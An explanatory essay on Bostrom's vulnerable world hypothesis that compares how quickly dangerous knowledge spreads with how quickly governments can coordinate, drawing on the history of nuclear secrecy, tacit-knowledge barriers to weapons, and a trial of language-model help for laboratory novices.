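# Reaction time after a dangerous discovery, and whether coordination can form within it

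## What is the argument that waiting for the danger to appear is too late?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing and international governance become far more effective than they are today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the hypothesis and first stated it precisely in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper in *Global Policy*. Bostrom thinks that if we wait for a specific danger to appear before building new institutions, there may be too little time left to build them.

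The worry predates Bostrom. According to LessWrong's reference entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bertrand Russell arguably voiced an early version in the House of Lords in 1945, when he asked whether a scientific society can go on existing or must destroy itself. Russell was speaking about the atomic bomb, the only such technology then known. Bostrom wants to cover inventions that nobody has made yet, so he needs terms that do not depend on any particular weapon.

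### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since he sees no sign that humanity has been especially careful or wise about what it invents. He also points out that nobody can put a ball back after drawing it.

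Bostrom admits that the urn is a crude picture. In its simple form, the colour of every ball comes as a complete surprise. In a more realistic version, a ball's texture would give some clue to its colour, and many rival prospectors would reach in at once. People might then get some warning of a dangerous discovery, but a researcher who noticed the warning and held back would delay the discovery only until a rival made it. Even a short delay can be worth having. Bostrom mentions one month, which could matter if the technology creates a significant risk in every month that passes without a defence.

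The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point attain "a set of capabilities" that makes its own devastation "extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts for over a decade, so it need not mean extinction. Losses on that scale are still far outside experience. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the world's population, and world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression.

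Bostrom calls the present world order the semi-anarchic default condition and describes it by three features. The first is a limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose. The second is a limited capacity for global governance. States have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with one another, particularly where vital security interests are at stake. The third is the diversity of human motives. Many actors pursue money, power, status or convenience, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

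The term is broader than "anarchy" as scholars of international relations use it, because it also covers disorder within states. Murder, for example, continues even in well-run countries that try hard to prevent it. Societies survive this because one murderer can do only so much harm, and Bostrom asks what would happen if that stopped being true.

He sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types:

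- Type 0: a technology carries a hidden risk, so that its discovery leads by default to devastation that nobody intended, as if a physics experiment turned out to convert the planet into strange matter.
- Type 1: a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual alone makes devastation extremely likely.
- Type 2a: powerful actors, usually states, gain the ability to devastate civilization and face incentives to use it, as they would if a nuclear first strike could safely disarm an enemy.
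- Type 2b: a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation, as in a version of global warming several times worse than the real one.

These types leave different amounts of time for a response. Dangerous emissions take years to build up, and governments can hold polluters to account afterwards, so a Type-2b danger may allow a long negotiation. There is no time to respond to a Type-0 danger, because the harm comes with the discovery. The argument about timing matters most for Types 1 and 2a, where people could in principle act between the discovery and the disaster. Bostrom's best-known example is a Type-1 danger.

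### Easy nukes

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". The remark annoyed Szilard, and on a walk afterwards he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard and expensive to make. Bostrom asks the reader to suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

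Szilard, in this story, sees at once that he must keep the discovery secret. But other physicists will sooner or later have the same idea, so his own silence is not enough and he must persuade them to stop publishing. If he gives no reason, few will listen. If he gives the reason, he has told more people how to make the bomb. Either way, Bostrom says, he is fighting a losing battle. (The real Szilard did ask colleagues to withhold work on fission, with partial success.)

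The dilemma is an instance of what Bostrom had earlier named an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguishes several forms, the first being specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, can be hazardous even without the details, because a suitably prepared person can work them out. Sometimes just learning that something is possible creates the hazard. Drawing attention to facts that are already public can also cause harm, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because someone who wants to do damage has many avenues to search and an anxious public debate can narrow the search.

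The attention hazard is perhaps the most awkward of these for anyone who hopes to organise a defence, because a warning can do harm even when it discloses nothing new. Suppressing information is also risky, since an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the secret is worth having. Bostrom cites the dispute over whether journals should publish certain results on avian flu, which he thinks probably drew more attention to the results than quiet publication would have.

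In the story, Szilard enlists Albert Einstein, they convince President Roosevelt, and the United States bans nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government cannot explain the ban in any detail. Universities close their physics departments, and the dismissed physicists speculate about the reason until some of them guess right. Some tell colleagues to impress them, and others publish because they think the ban is pointless or wrong. In reality, the writer Howard Morland had a similar motive in 1979, when the American magazine *The Progressive* published what he had learned about the design of the hydrogen bomb. He defended publication on the ground that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from scrutiny.

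Such a secret is likely to get out if enough people know it, even if they all mean well. If *n* people know it and each has an independent probability *p* of publishing, the probability that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as *n* grows. For example, if *p* is 1 per cent, the chance of publication is 63 per cent with 100 people and more than 99 per cent with 500. Bostrom and two co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse when the people involved share the same goals and differ only in their judgement, because the decision then falls to whoever most overestimates the benefits of publishing.

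The government's other option is to remove the ingredients. It could not ban metal, which no civilization can do without, but it could ban glass and seize batteries. Even then, fragments of glass would remain for a long time and some people would hide their batteries. Bostrom expects that cities would burn, that people would flee them, and that the authorities would turn to informers, house raids and summary execution for possessing banned materials. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, there is a civil war with nuclear weapons. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter. In a world of about eight billion people, that is more than 8,000, and a few hundred of them, each acting alone, could destroy a few hundred cities.

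Real physics contains no such device, but Bostrom replies that nobody knew this in 1933. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) adds some support from the history of the actual bomb. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry and still expected that the bomb would never go off. The energy in a nuclear weapon also doesn't explain its cost. Nielsen estimates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost around $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices, whereas the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Most of that money went towards obtaining fissile material, and people had to discover that a bomb needed it.

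Nielsen also imagines a planet where known chemistry would allow a catastrophe that is easy to cause. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires, and its sands are grains of magnesium under a thin coat of oxide. The inhabitants have hardly ever seen a fire and would find the idea of a planet-wide one absurd. Once they understand the chemistry, they can start one with a little oxygen and an intense spark. Recognising the danger takes more or less the same knowledge as causing it. This is an extreme case, and I know of no reason to think it typical, but it shows how a civilization might have almost no time between learning of a danger and being exposed to it.

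The easy nukes story gives no dates. Bostrom writes that the secret would come out "sooner or later – probably sooner", and the outcome depends on how soon. Governments might have time to prepare if the secret held for thirty years, but not if it held for thirty days.

### The timing argument

Near the end of his paper, Bostrom answers readers who would accept stronger governance once a threat was clear but see no reason for it now. His reply amounts to four premises and a conclusion.

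1. International agreement takes time at every stage. Somebody has to explain why an arrangement is necessary and answer objections, after which governments must negotiate terms that all can accept, settle the details and set up the institutions that will carry them out.
2. Holdouts and domestic opposition can add decades. By the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another that had agreed may have changed its mind.
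3. The interval between the moment when everyone can clearly see the danger and the moment when protection must be in place could be short, in the worst case a matter of hours or days.
4. The interval could even be negative, if the danger is of a kind that people can deny or that nobody can explain widely without spreading it.
5. It is therefore "problematic" to rely on spontaneous international cooperation to save the day.

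The "hours or days" in the third premise comes from Bostrom's discussion of surveillance; of treaties he says only that the interval could be short. He imagines that a leading biology laboratory published an article last week, and that a blogger is now explaining how anyone could use the result for mass destruction. *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a later and plainer version of the argument by Bostrom and van der Merwe, puts two days between the article and the blog post. A state that had not already built its monitoring system could not build one in that time. The figure of "hours or days" also applies to treaties, because it describes how quickly the danger arrives, which is the same for diplomats and the police.

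The reaction window is the time from when a danger can be recognised to when protection must be working. The response time is the time needed to recognise the danger, agree on measures and put them into effect. Protection comes in time only if the response time is no longer than the window. Premises 1 and 2 give reasons to expect a long response time, and premises 3 and 4 give reasons to fear a short window. If people improvise cooperation only after a danger appears (ad hoc coordination), the whole response has to fit into the window. With standing capacity (institutions, legal powers, technical systems or draft agreements that exist beforehand), part of the work is done before the window opens. Bostrom's most drastic example of standing capacity is a surveillance system that states build early and hold in reserve.

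The interval can be negative because Bostrom measures it from the point when the vulnerability is "clearly visible to all", and devastation can come before then. A few specialists may see the danger years earlier, and those years count towards the reaction window as defined above. But the extra years are of little use to governments if the specialists cannot convince anyone or dare not try. Faster negotiation would not help in such a case, because negotiation would not have begun before the devastation.

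Premise 4 also connects the timing argument to Szilard's dilemma, because with an information hazard the window and the response time are not independent. A treaty needs the consent of many governments, and often of legislatures and voters, and somebody has to describe the danger to them to get it. Each description may bring forward the day when the wrong person understands the danger. A broader and more open process may therefore leave less time to reach agreement. Secret talks between a few governments would avoid some of this, but would leave everyone else outside the arrangement.

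The premises show that a response might come too late, but they don't estimate how often it would. This is enough to call relying on improvised cooperation "problematic", since a plan that fails in some plausible cases is a poor one to rely on when failure means the death of a billion people, but it falls well short of showing that such cooperation is hopeless. Bostrom and van der Merwe put it more mildly, writing that relying on it "might not be wise".

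A single powerful state could avoid the delays of negotiation by imposing a solution on everyone else. Bostrom accepts that this could be faster, but he observes that a state able to do it would already have an overwhelming advantage in power, so the world would have had a weak or latent form of global governance before the danger appeared.

### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed, because the hypothesis applies only if the semi-anarchic default condition persists. Readers sometimes mistake the paper for a prediction of doom or a manifesto for world government.

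Nielsen approves of this stance because a question can be worth asking before anyone knows the answer. He offers a rough converse, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic state. Both hypotheses could be true, because Bostrom's threshold is lower: the death of 15 per cent of the population or a decade of halved output. A technology could reliably cause a disaster of that size without ever ending civilization. Nielsen recognizes that his hypothesis is not the logical negation of Bostrom's, and he prefers to think of a continuum of positions between them.

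Bostrom writes that the argument gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger preventive policing and global governance, meaning a reason that counts in their favour but may be outweighed. He says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he lists weighty considerations on the other side. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everybody. A world government could fall into the wrong hands and leave no rival system to show that a better way exists. Bostrom does not try to decide which side is stronger overall. He also says the argument supports only the capacity to suppress acts that nearly everyone abhors and to solve coordination problems where failure would mean devastation.

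The timing argument doesn't require the full hypothesis to be true. A gray ball can also spread faster than governments respond and do serious harm short of devastation. Real technologies can therefore provide evidence for or against the premises about speed, even though none has been a black ball.

### The Cold War as evidence

Bostrom's main historical evidence is nuclear disarmament. Throughout the Cold War, an accident or a runaway crisis could have started a nuclear war at any time, and both superpowers accepted that the threat was real. At the peak in 1986, they held about 70,000 warheads by the count Bostrom uses, or "more than 60,000" according to Bostrom and van der Merwe. Scrapping all or most of them would have reduced the risk substantially and might have saved a great deal of money, since the United States alone spent $9.3 trillion in 2018 dollars on the nuclear arms race. Several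 decades of effort produced limited disarmament.

This supports the second premise because ignorance of the problem and doubt that it exists, which often explain slow cooperation, do not explain it well here. Governments knew what the weapons could do and had decades to talk, yet they did not fully solve the problem. Bostrom blames the absence of any authority that could enforce a treaty and compel the parties to compromise. If he is right, better information and more time are not enough to produce an agreement.

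States would not necessarily be as slow to respond to a greater danger. Bostrom himself raises the objection that perhaps the world failed to remove the risk of nuclear war because the risk was not great enough, and a higher one would have produced the will to act. He calls that "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization" and adds that a more dangerous technology might also be harder to govern, for instance because it offered stronger temptations to cheat. Both replies are reasonable, but they show only that nobody should count on a quick response, not that the response would be slow.

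Bostrom's own notes give further reason for caution, because people who agreed that the nuclear threat was real disagreed about its size. One estimate he cites gives the superpowers less than an even chance of having avoided nuclear war, and President Kennedy put the risk during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, however, think the probability was always very low. A government that leaned towards Waltz's view would have had little reason to hurry.

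The states that owned the weapons also thought they were useful. Nuclear strategists widely believe that by the mid-1960s each side could absorb a first strike and still retaliate, and that this made war less likely. Disarming would have meant giving up what seemed to be keeping the peace. Bostrom allows that nuclear arsenals may also have saved money overall by reducing spending on conventional forces. With easy nukes, by contrast, no government would gain from its own citizens being able to blow up cities at will, so states would have a much stronger common interest in stopping them, even if they quarrelled over the cost and intrusiveness of the controls. The Cold War is therefore good evidence about Type 2a, where the dangerous actors are the same states that have to reach the agreement, but I would put much less weight on it for Type 1.

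Disarmament is an important case of slow coordination, but it is only one case and was about the most demanding measure available, so it cannot settle how long coordination takes in general. Bostrom gives treaties and anti-proliferation efforts part of the credit for keeping the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. He also notes that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, succeeded, while efforts against global warming have so far inspired little confidence.

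Bostrom expects a sufficiently visible catastrophe to speed up politics. In the easy nukes story, measures that were unthinkable become popular after a few cities are destroyed. But that urgency comes only with the destruction the measures were meant to prevent, and he fears that the will to act may never form if a danger gives no such demonstration in advance. Whether waiting is a reasonable policy therefore depends on two empirical questions: how fast a dangerous capability spreads from the people who discover it to people who would misuse it, and how fast governments, firms and scientists can coordinate to stop them.

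## What decides how long the world has to react?

A dangerous discovery does no harm until somebody uses it, and several things usually have to happen first. The discovery becomes known through publication or a leak. Other experts repeat it. Somebody finds an easier method that people with less training can use. A would-be user then has to get materials and equipment, and has to be willing to go through with it. These stages can overlap, and each can take anything from hours to decades.

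The reaction window depends on how long the stages take and on when people can first recognise the danger. Szilard could see where a nuclear chain reaction might lead before anyone had produced one, so his window opened early. If nobody notices a danger until a simple method is already circulating, the years that experts spent on replication are of no use to anyone. A response arrives in time only if

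R + A + I ≤ W

where R, A and I are the parts of the response time that go on recognition, agreement and implementation, and W is the reaction window. The sum assumes that each step waits for the one before. Governments that start building while they are still negotiating can save some time.

All four quantities are lengths of time, so they can be compared. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) propose a related comparison, subtracting society's capacity to control AI from the capabilities of AI systems, but they concede that neither has an agreed measure. They also point out that a widening gap need not mean disaster if the existing safeguards have enough margin. Similarly, a shrinking window does no harm as long as the response still fits into it.

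### Where the delays come from

Secrecy can delay the second stage, though perhaps not for long. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that attempts to keep military science separate from open science succeed for "perhaps half a decade". Von Neumann knew weapons research well, but he offered no data for this estimate.

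With nuclear weapons, the slowest stage has mostly been getting the materials. The three students in the Nth Country Experiment, described in Nautilus's *How three students designed an atomic bomb*, produced a credible design using a library but had no fissile material. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists some of what a state needs to go further: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, institutions that can run a large construction project, and somewhere to test the device. Few of these are things a person could assemble unnoticed.

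Clancy, drawing on the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, writes that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the difficulty of doing the biology, and that materials have mattered less. The delay therefore comes from the time others need to replicate and simplify the work. But a software exploit is itself a program, so anyone can copy it for free and run it without understanding it. Once it exists, little slows its spread, and the first attack sometimes comes before the vendor has released a fix.

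The last stage depends on how much harm one successful team can do. Bostrom imagines a weapon that five semi-skilled people could build in a year. If it is a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotonnes, he thinks most cities might escape. If it is a biological agent that could kill billions after one release, he expects civilization to be destroyed "within a few years". The biological agent is no easier to make, but only one team would have to succeed, rather than many.

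Bostrom also softens his "hours or days" by accepting that a black ball might at first be hard to use and need special equipment, and that several years could pass before an average person could master it. During that time, the only people able to use it might be bioscientists in one type of laboratory. Closer screening of applicants for those jobs could then reduce the risk appreciably, and the delay would give governments a chance to prepare something more lasting. By contrast, in the case of the blog post that turns last week's article into a weapon for everyone, simplification takes a few days and the materials are already everywhere.

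### A worked example

How long such a reprieve lasts depends on how fast the number of capable people grows. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, which come from no published estimate. Suppose that 100 people can use a dangerous technology at first, that their number doubles every six months, and that each of them has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. (Bostrom's one in a million is the share of people who belong to the apocalyptic residual. Here it is a yearly probability for each capable person, which is a different quantity.)

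After *t* years there are N₀e^(gt) empowered actors, where N₀ = 100 and g = ln 2 / 0.5, or about 1.39 per year. Multiplying by *p*, the one-in-a-million chance, gives the rate at which catastrophes occur at that moment. Adding up this rate from the start to year T gives pN₀(e^(gT) − 1)/g, and the probability of at least one catastrophe by then is

P(T) = 1 − exp(−pN₀(e^(gT) − 1)/g)

The probability that anything has gone wrong is about 0.1 per cent after two years, 7 per cent after five, 26 per cent after six and 69 per cent after seven. The number of empowered actors grows from 1,600 after two years, which is few enough to screen, to 1.6 million after seven. A government that waited for incidents before acting would probably see none until the number of people it had to watch was very large.

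Nobody can know in advance when the catastrophe will happen, so the length of the window depends on how much risk people will accept. At a 10 per cent risk, the window in this example is 5.3 years. A response that takes five years falls within that window, but one that takes seven will more likely than not be too late.

Making willing actors ten times rarer helps less than one might expect. Ten is about 2 to the power 3.3, so the population makes up the difference in 3.3 doublings, or 1.7 years. The doubling time matters more:

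| Doubling time | Time until the risk reaches 10% | Time until it reaches 50% | Delay if willing actors are ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.9 years | 3.6 years | 0.8 years |
| 6 months | 5.3 years | 6.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 1 year | 9.5 years | 12.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 2 years | 17.0 years | 22.5 years | 6.6 years |

Bostrom also doubts that reducing the number of willing people would help much, but for another reason. He suggests that halving this group, which he calls the apocalyptic residual, might reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows to within several orders of magnitude how many willing people a future technology would require before it devastated civilization. It could be one or hundreds. Halving the residual shrinks it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so it saves civilization only if the number required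 lies in the narrow range between the old size and the new one.

The example omits a good deal, including any limit on the number of empowered actors. At this rate, everyone on Earth would be one after about 13 years. If the number stopped growing at 10,000, which it would reach after 3.3 years, the risk would settle at about 1 per cent a year, and a catastrophe would take some 72 years, rather than 6.6, to become as likely as not. The example also omits defences. Bostrom says a vulnerability closes once society can afford to keep the damage within acceptable limits, and the yearly risk would fall as such protection spread.

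The example also treats every actor's decision as independent. Bostrom expects that a first nuclear attack by an individual would give other people the idea, so one catastrophe could make the next more likely. Willing people may also find one another and form a group that can do things none of them could do alone.

Actual forecasts for biology show risk growing much more slowly. Clancy reports the results of a tournament in which 170 people, about half of them experts and half generalists with a good forecasting record, debated such risks at length. They estimated the probability that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The median generalist estimate was 0.25 per cent by the end of 2030, 1.5 per cent by 2050 and 4 per cent by 2100. The median expert estimates were about 1.2, 8 and 10 per cent. These forecasts are hard to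 reconcile with the number of capable people doubling every six months without limit. The forecasters may have expected slow diffusion, good defences or very few people with the motive, but we can't tell which from the medians.

### Knowledge and skill

So far the example has assumed that the number of empowered actors keeps growing. There is a fair amount of evidence, at least for weapons, that this number grows more slowly than news of a dangerous technique spreads, because not everyone who reads about the technique can carry it out.

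The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which they cannot fully pass on in words. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, couldn't explain how they do it. MacKenzie and Spinardi think that designing a nuclear weapon depends partly on tacit knowledge. They draw on the wartime work at Los Alamos, interviews with nearly fifty current or retired staff of weapons laboratories, and the later spread of the bomb to other states.

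The physicists at Los Alamos badly underestimated the engineering needed to build an atomic bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article on their research, that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems. Half a century later, American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted in interviews that the programs could not replace human judgement. The United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers at the time.

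The Soviet case is more striking but harder to interpret. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it, with Stalin's full support, and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute part of the delay to skills that the Soviet team had to develop for itself. But they also say that producing plutonium in a country devastated by war took a massive effort, and we can't tell from the total time how much each factor contributed. Britain's experience is hard to explain by a lack of tacit knowledge alone. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb and presumably brought some tacit knowledge home, yet the British copy also took longer than the original. They may have lacked the skills of the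 rest of the team, or the delay may have had more to do with industry and money.

MacKenzie and Spinardi do not claim that the need for skill makes a bomb impossible. In the version of their argument in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, they concede that later programmes can learn from earlier ones how hard the task is, that civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons work can supply some of the relevant skills, and that nobody can rule out a simpler route to a crude device. They also say that control over fissile material had been the most prominent barrier until then. Skill would matter most if that control failed and a group could buy the material.

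Their best-known conclusion qualifies Bostrom's remark that nobody can put a ball back into the urn. If weapons design stopped and the designers died without training successors, their tacit knowledge would die with them. The textbooks would remain, but a later generation would have to reinvent much of the rest. The world would then regain some time to react, after a gap of perhaps two generations.

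The evidence about skill is, if anything, stronger for biological weapons. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, attributes the success or failure of a weapons programme largely to its organisation, management and social environment. Her 2014 book with the same main title, based on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, describes the work as slow, expensive and usually disappointing, however much a government spends. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so a written protocol is a poor substitute for experience.

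The book also covers the Iraqi and South African programmes and Aum Shinrikyo's, according to Adalja's (2015) review, *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* When Adalja gave talks describing biological weapons as fairly easy to make, audiences kept asking him why nobody had carried out a large attack. He admits that his answers usually did not satisfy even him. Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation is that the weapons are not easy to make.

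Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, is a good test of this answer because it had the will. Bostrom describes it as a well-resourced group that sought both nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. It never got a biological weapon to work. Ouagrham-Gormley finds that the organisational and management problems that held back state programmes also held back Aum. Secrecy made these problems worse. People learn laboratory skills by working alongside those who already have them, and a group hiding from the police can't recruit widely, discuss its failures with outsiders or let its own members talk freely to one another.

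In the 1990s, Aum had money and murderous intent, but these were not enough for it to succeed with biological weapons. One group's failure is weak evidence about whether the next would fail. The barrier was also specific to biology, since the sect then turned to a chemical weapon and killed people with it.

### Can tools replace skill?

But an attacker may not need to have the skill. Companies sell kits, instruments and laboratory services that do what once took years of training, and software may now supply some of the advice. Clancy thinks AI could dramatically lower the barriers to biological weapons. He cites a working paper in which Soice and colleagues used language models as tutors on the subject, but he also reports the criticism that they didn't compare the models with an ordinary search engine. He is unsure how far anyone could get without the tacit knowledge that is missing from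 the texts these models are trained on.

Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that new tools, including AI, remove the need for skill, because they require new expertise to deal with the problems they create, according to George Mason University's (2024) summary of a podcast with her. Iraq's nuclear programme offers some support for this view. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, Iraq was among the most successful buyers of nuclear equipment, but its staff needed time to learn how to operate it, and by its defeat in the Gulf War Iraq had still not solved the problems of producing fissile material or designing a weapon. Ordering a finished product replaces skill more completely than buying equipment does, because the customer doesn't have to run the machine that made it, although the supplier can refuse the order.

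*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a real laboratory, without instruction, on tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 per cent).

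These numbers are too small to show that the AI did not help. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

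Other measures favour the AI group somewhat. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In that group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which would make sense if much of the skill is learned by watching.

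The cell-growing results are also a reason not to rely too much on tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues expected the task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it using only the internet. Specialists may regard some skills as tacit only because nobody had tried to learn them from videos.

The trial was easier than an attacker's task in some ways, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to join the steps into a complete project. It was harder in others, because participants had only about 156 hours and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. Models have also improved since the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

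About one novice in seventeen completed the core sequence. If a skill barrier stopped the other sixteen and the number of capable people still doubled every six months, as in the worked example, the barrier would add roughly two years to the window. By the same calculation, a tool that raised everyone's success rate by a factor of 2.6, the top of the range in the trial, would shorten the window by about eight months. A barrier would add much more time if it slowed or capped that growth, as the need for years of training alongside experts might. An eight-week trial of one generation of models can't show whether AI is removing any such cap.

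The study by Hong and colleagues also shows little about people who are already trained, who would be the first to be able to use the discovery in Bostrom's several-year reprieve. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often cannot tell when a model's answer is wrong or what to ask next, and they contrast their result with recent work in which AI sped up research by trained scientists. AI might therefore shorten the time experts take to replicate a finding well before it makes the technique easy for everyone else.

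## How fast did nuclear weapons knowledge spread, and when did controls arrive?

The atomic bomb is a good test of the timing argument because historians can date both its spread and the attempts to control it. The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in December 1938. The United States tested a bomb six and a half years later, and the Soviet Union tested one four years after that. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect more than 31 years after the discovery.

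| Date | Spread | Control |
|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann split uranium | |
| Early 1939 | Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explain the result | |
| March–April 1939 | Physicists in Paris publish their neutron measurements | Szilard's secrecy scheme fails |
| Spring 1940 | Frisch and Rudolf Peierls show that a bomb is feasible | |
| June 1940 | | American physicists start to censor their own journals |
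| July 1945 | First American test (Trinity) | |
| March–June 1946 | | Acheson-Lilienthal report, then the Baruch Plan |
| August 1949 | First Soviet test | |
| October 1952 | First British test | |
| 1957 | | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| February 1960 | First French test | |
| October 1964 | First Chinese test | |
| July 1968 | | Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature |
| March 1970 | | Non-Proliferation Treaty enters into force |
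| 1974, 1998, 2006 | First tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea | |

Israel, the remaining nuclear state by most counts, has never confirmed that it has the weapons.

### The attempt to keep fission secret

Szilard started asking for secrecy in 1935, more than three years before the discovery of fission. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 article in *Physics Today*, reconstructs what he did from the physicists' letters and from interviews. Szilard proposed to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. He expected many people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected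 him of wanting money, since he had taken out a patent.

Accounts of Szilard's patent differ. Weart writes that Szilard persuaded the British government to keep it secret because of the danger. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of a case study by Katja Grace, calls his purpose unclear and concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. Both accounts could be right, since keeping a patent secret does not stop other people from having the same idea.

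News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. When he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work quiet, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account, the push for secrecy came largely from a few foreign-born physicists, because their American-born colleagues were so unused to military applications of their science.

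On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. He explained that fission might release neutrons, that these might start a chain reaction, and that physicists might then have to stop publishing. He would send a cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his work on fission but not secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had given up. In mid-March they published the news that fission does release neutrons.

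The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and had just sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and Edward Teller pressed for secrecy. Fermi disliked the idea, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. On 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists keep submitting papers, so that the date of receipt would prove who was first, but that journals hold them back. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts, and a rival group in Washington promised to withhold its future papers.

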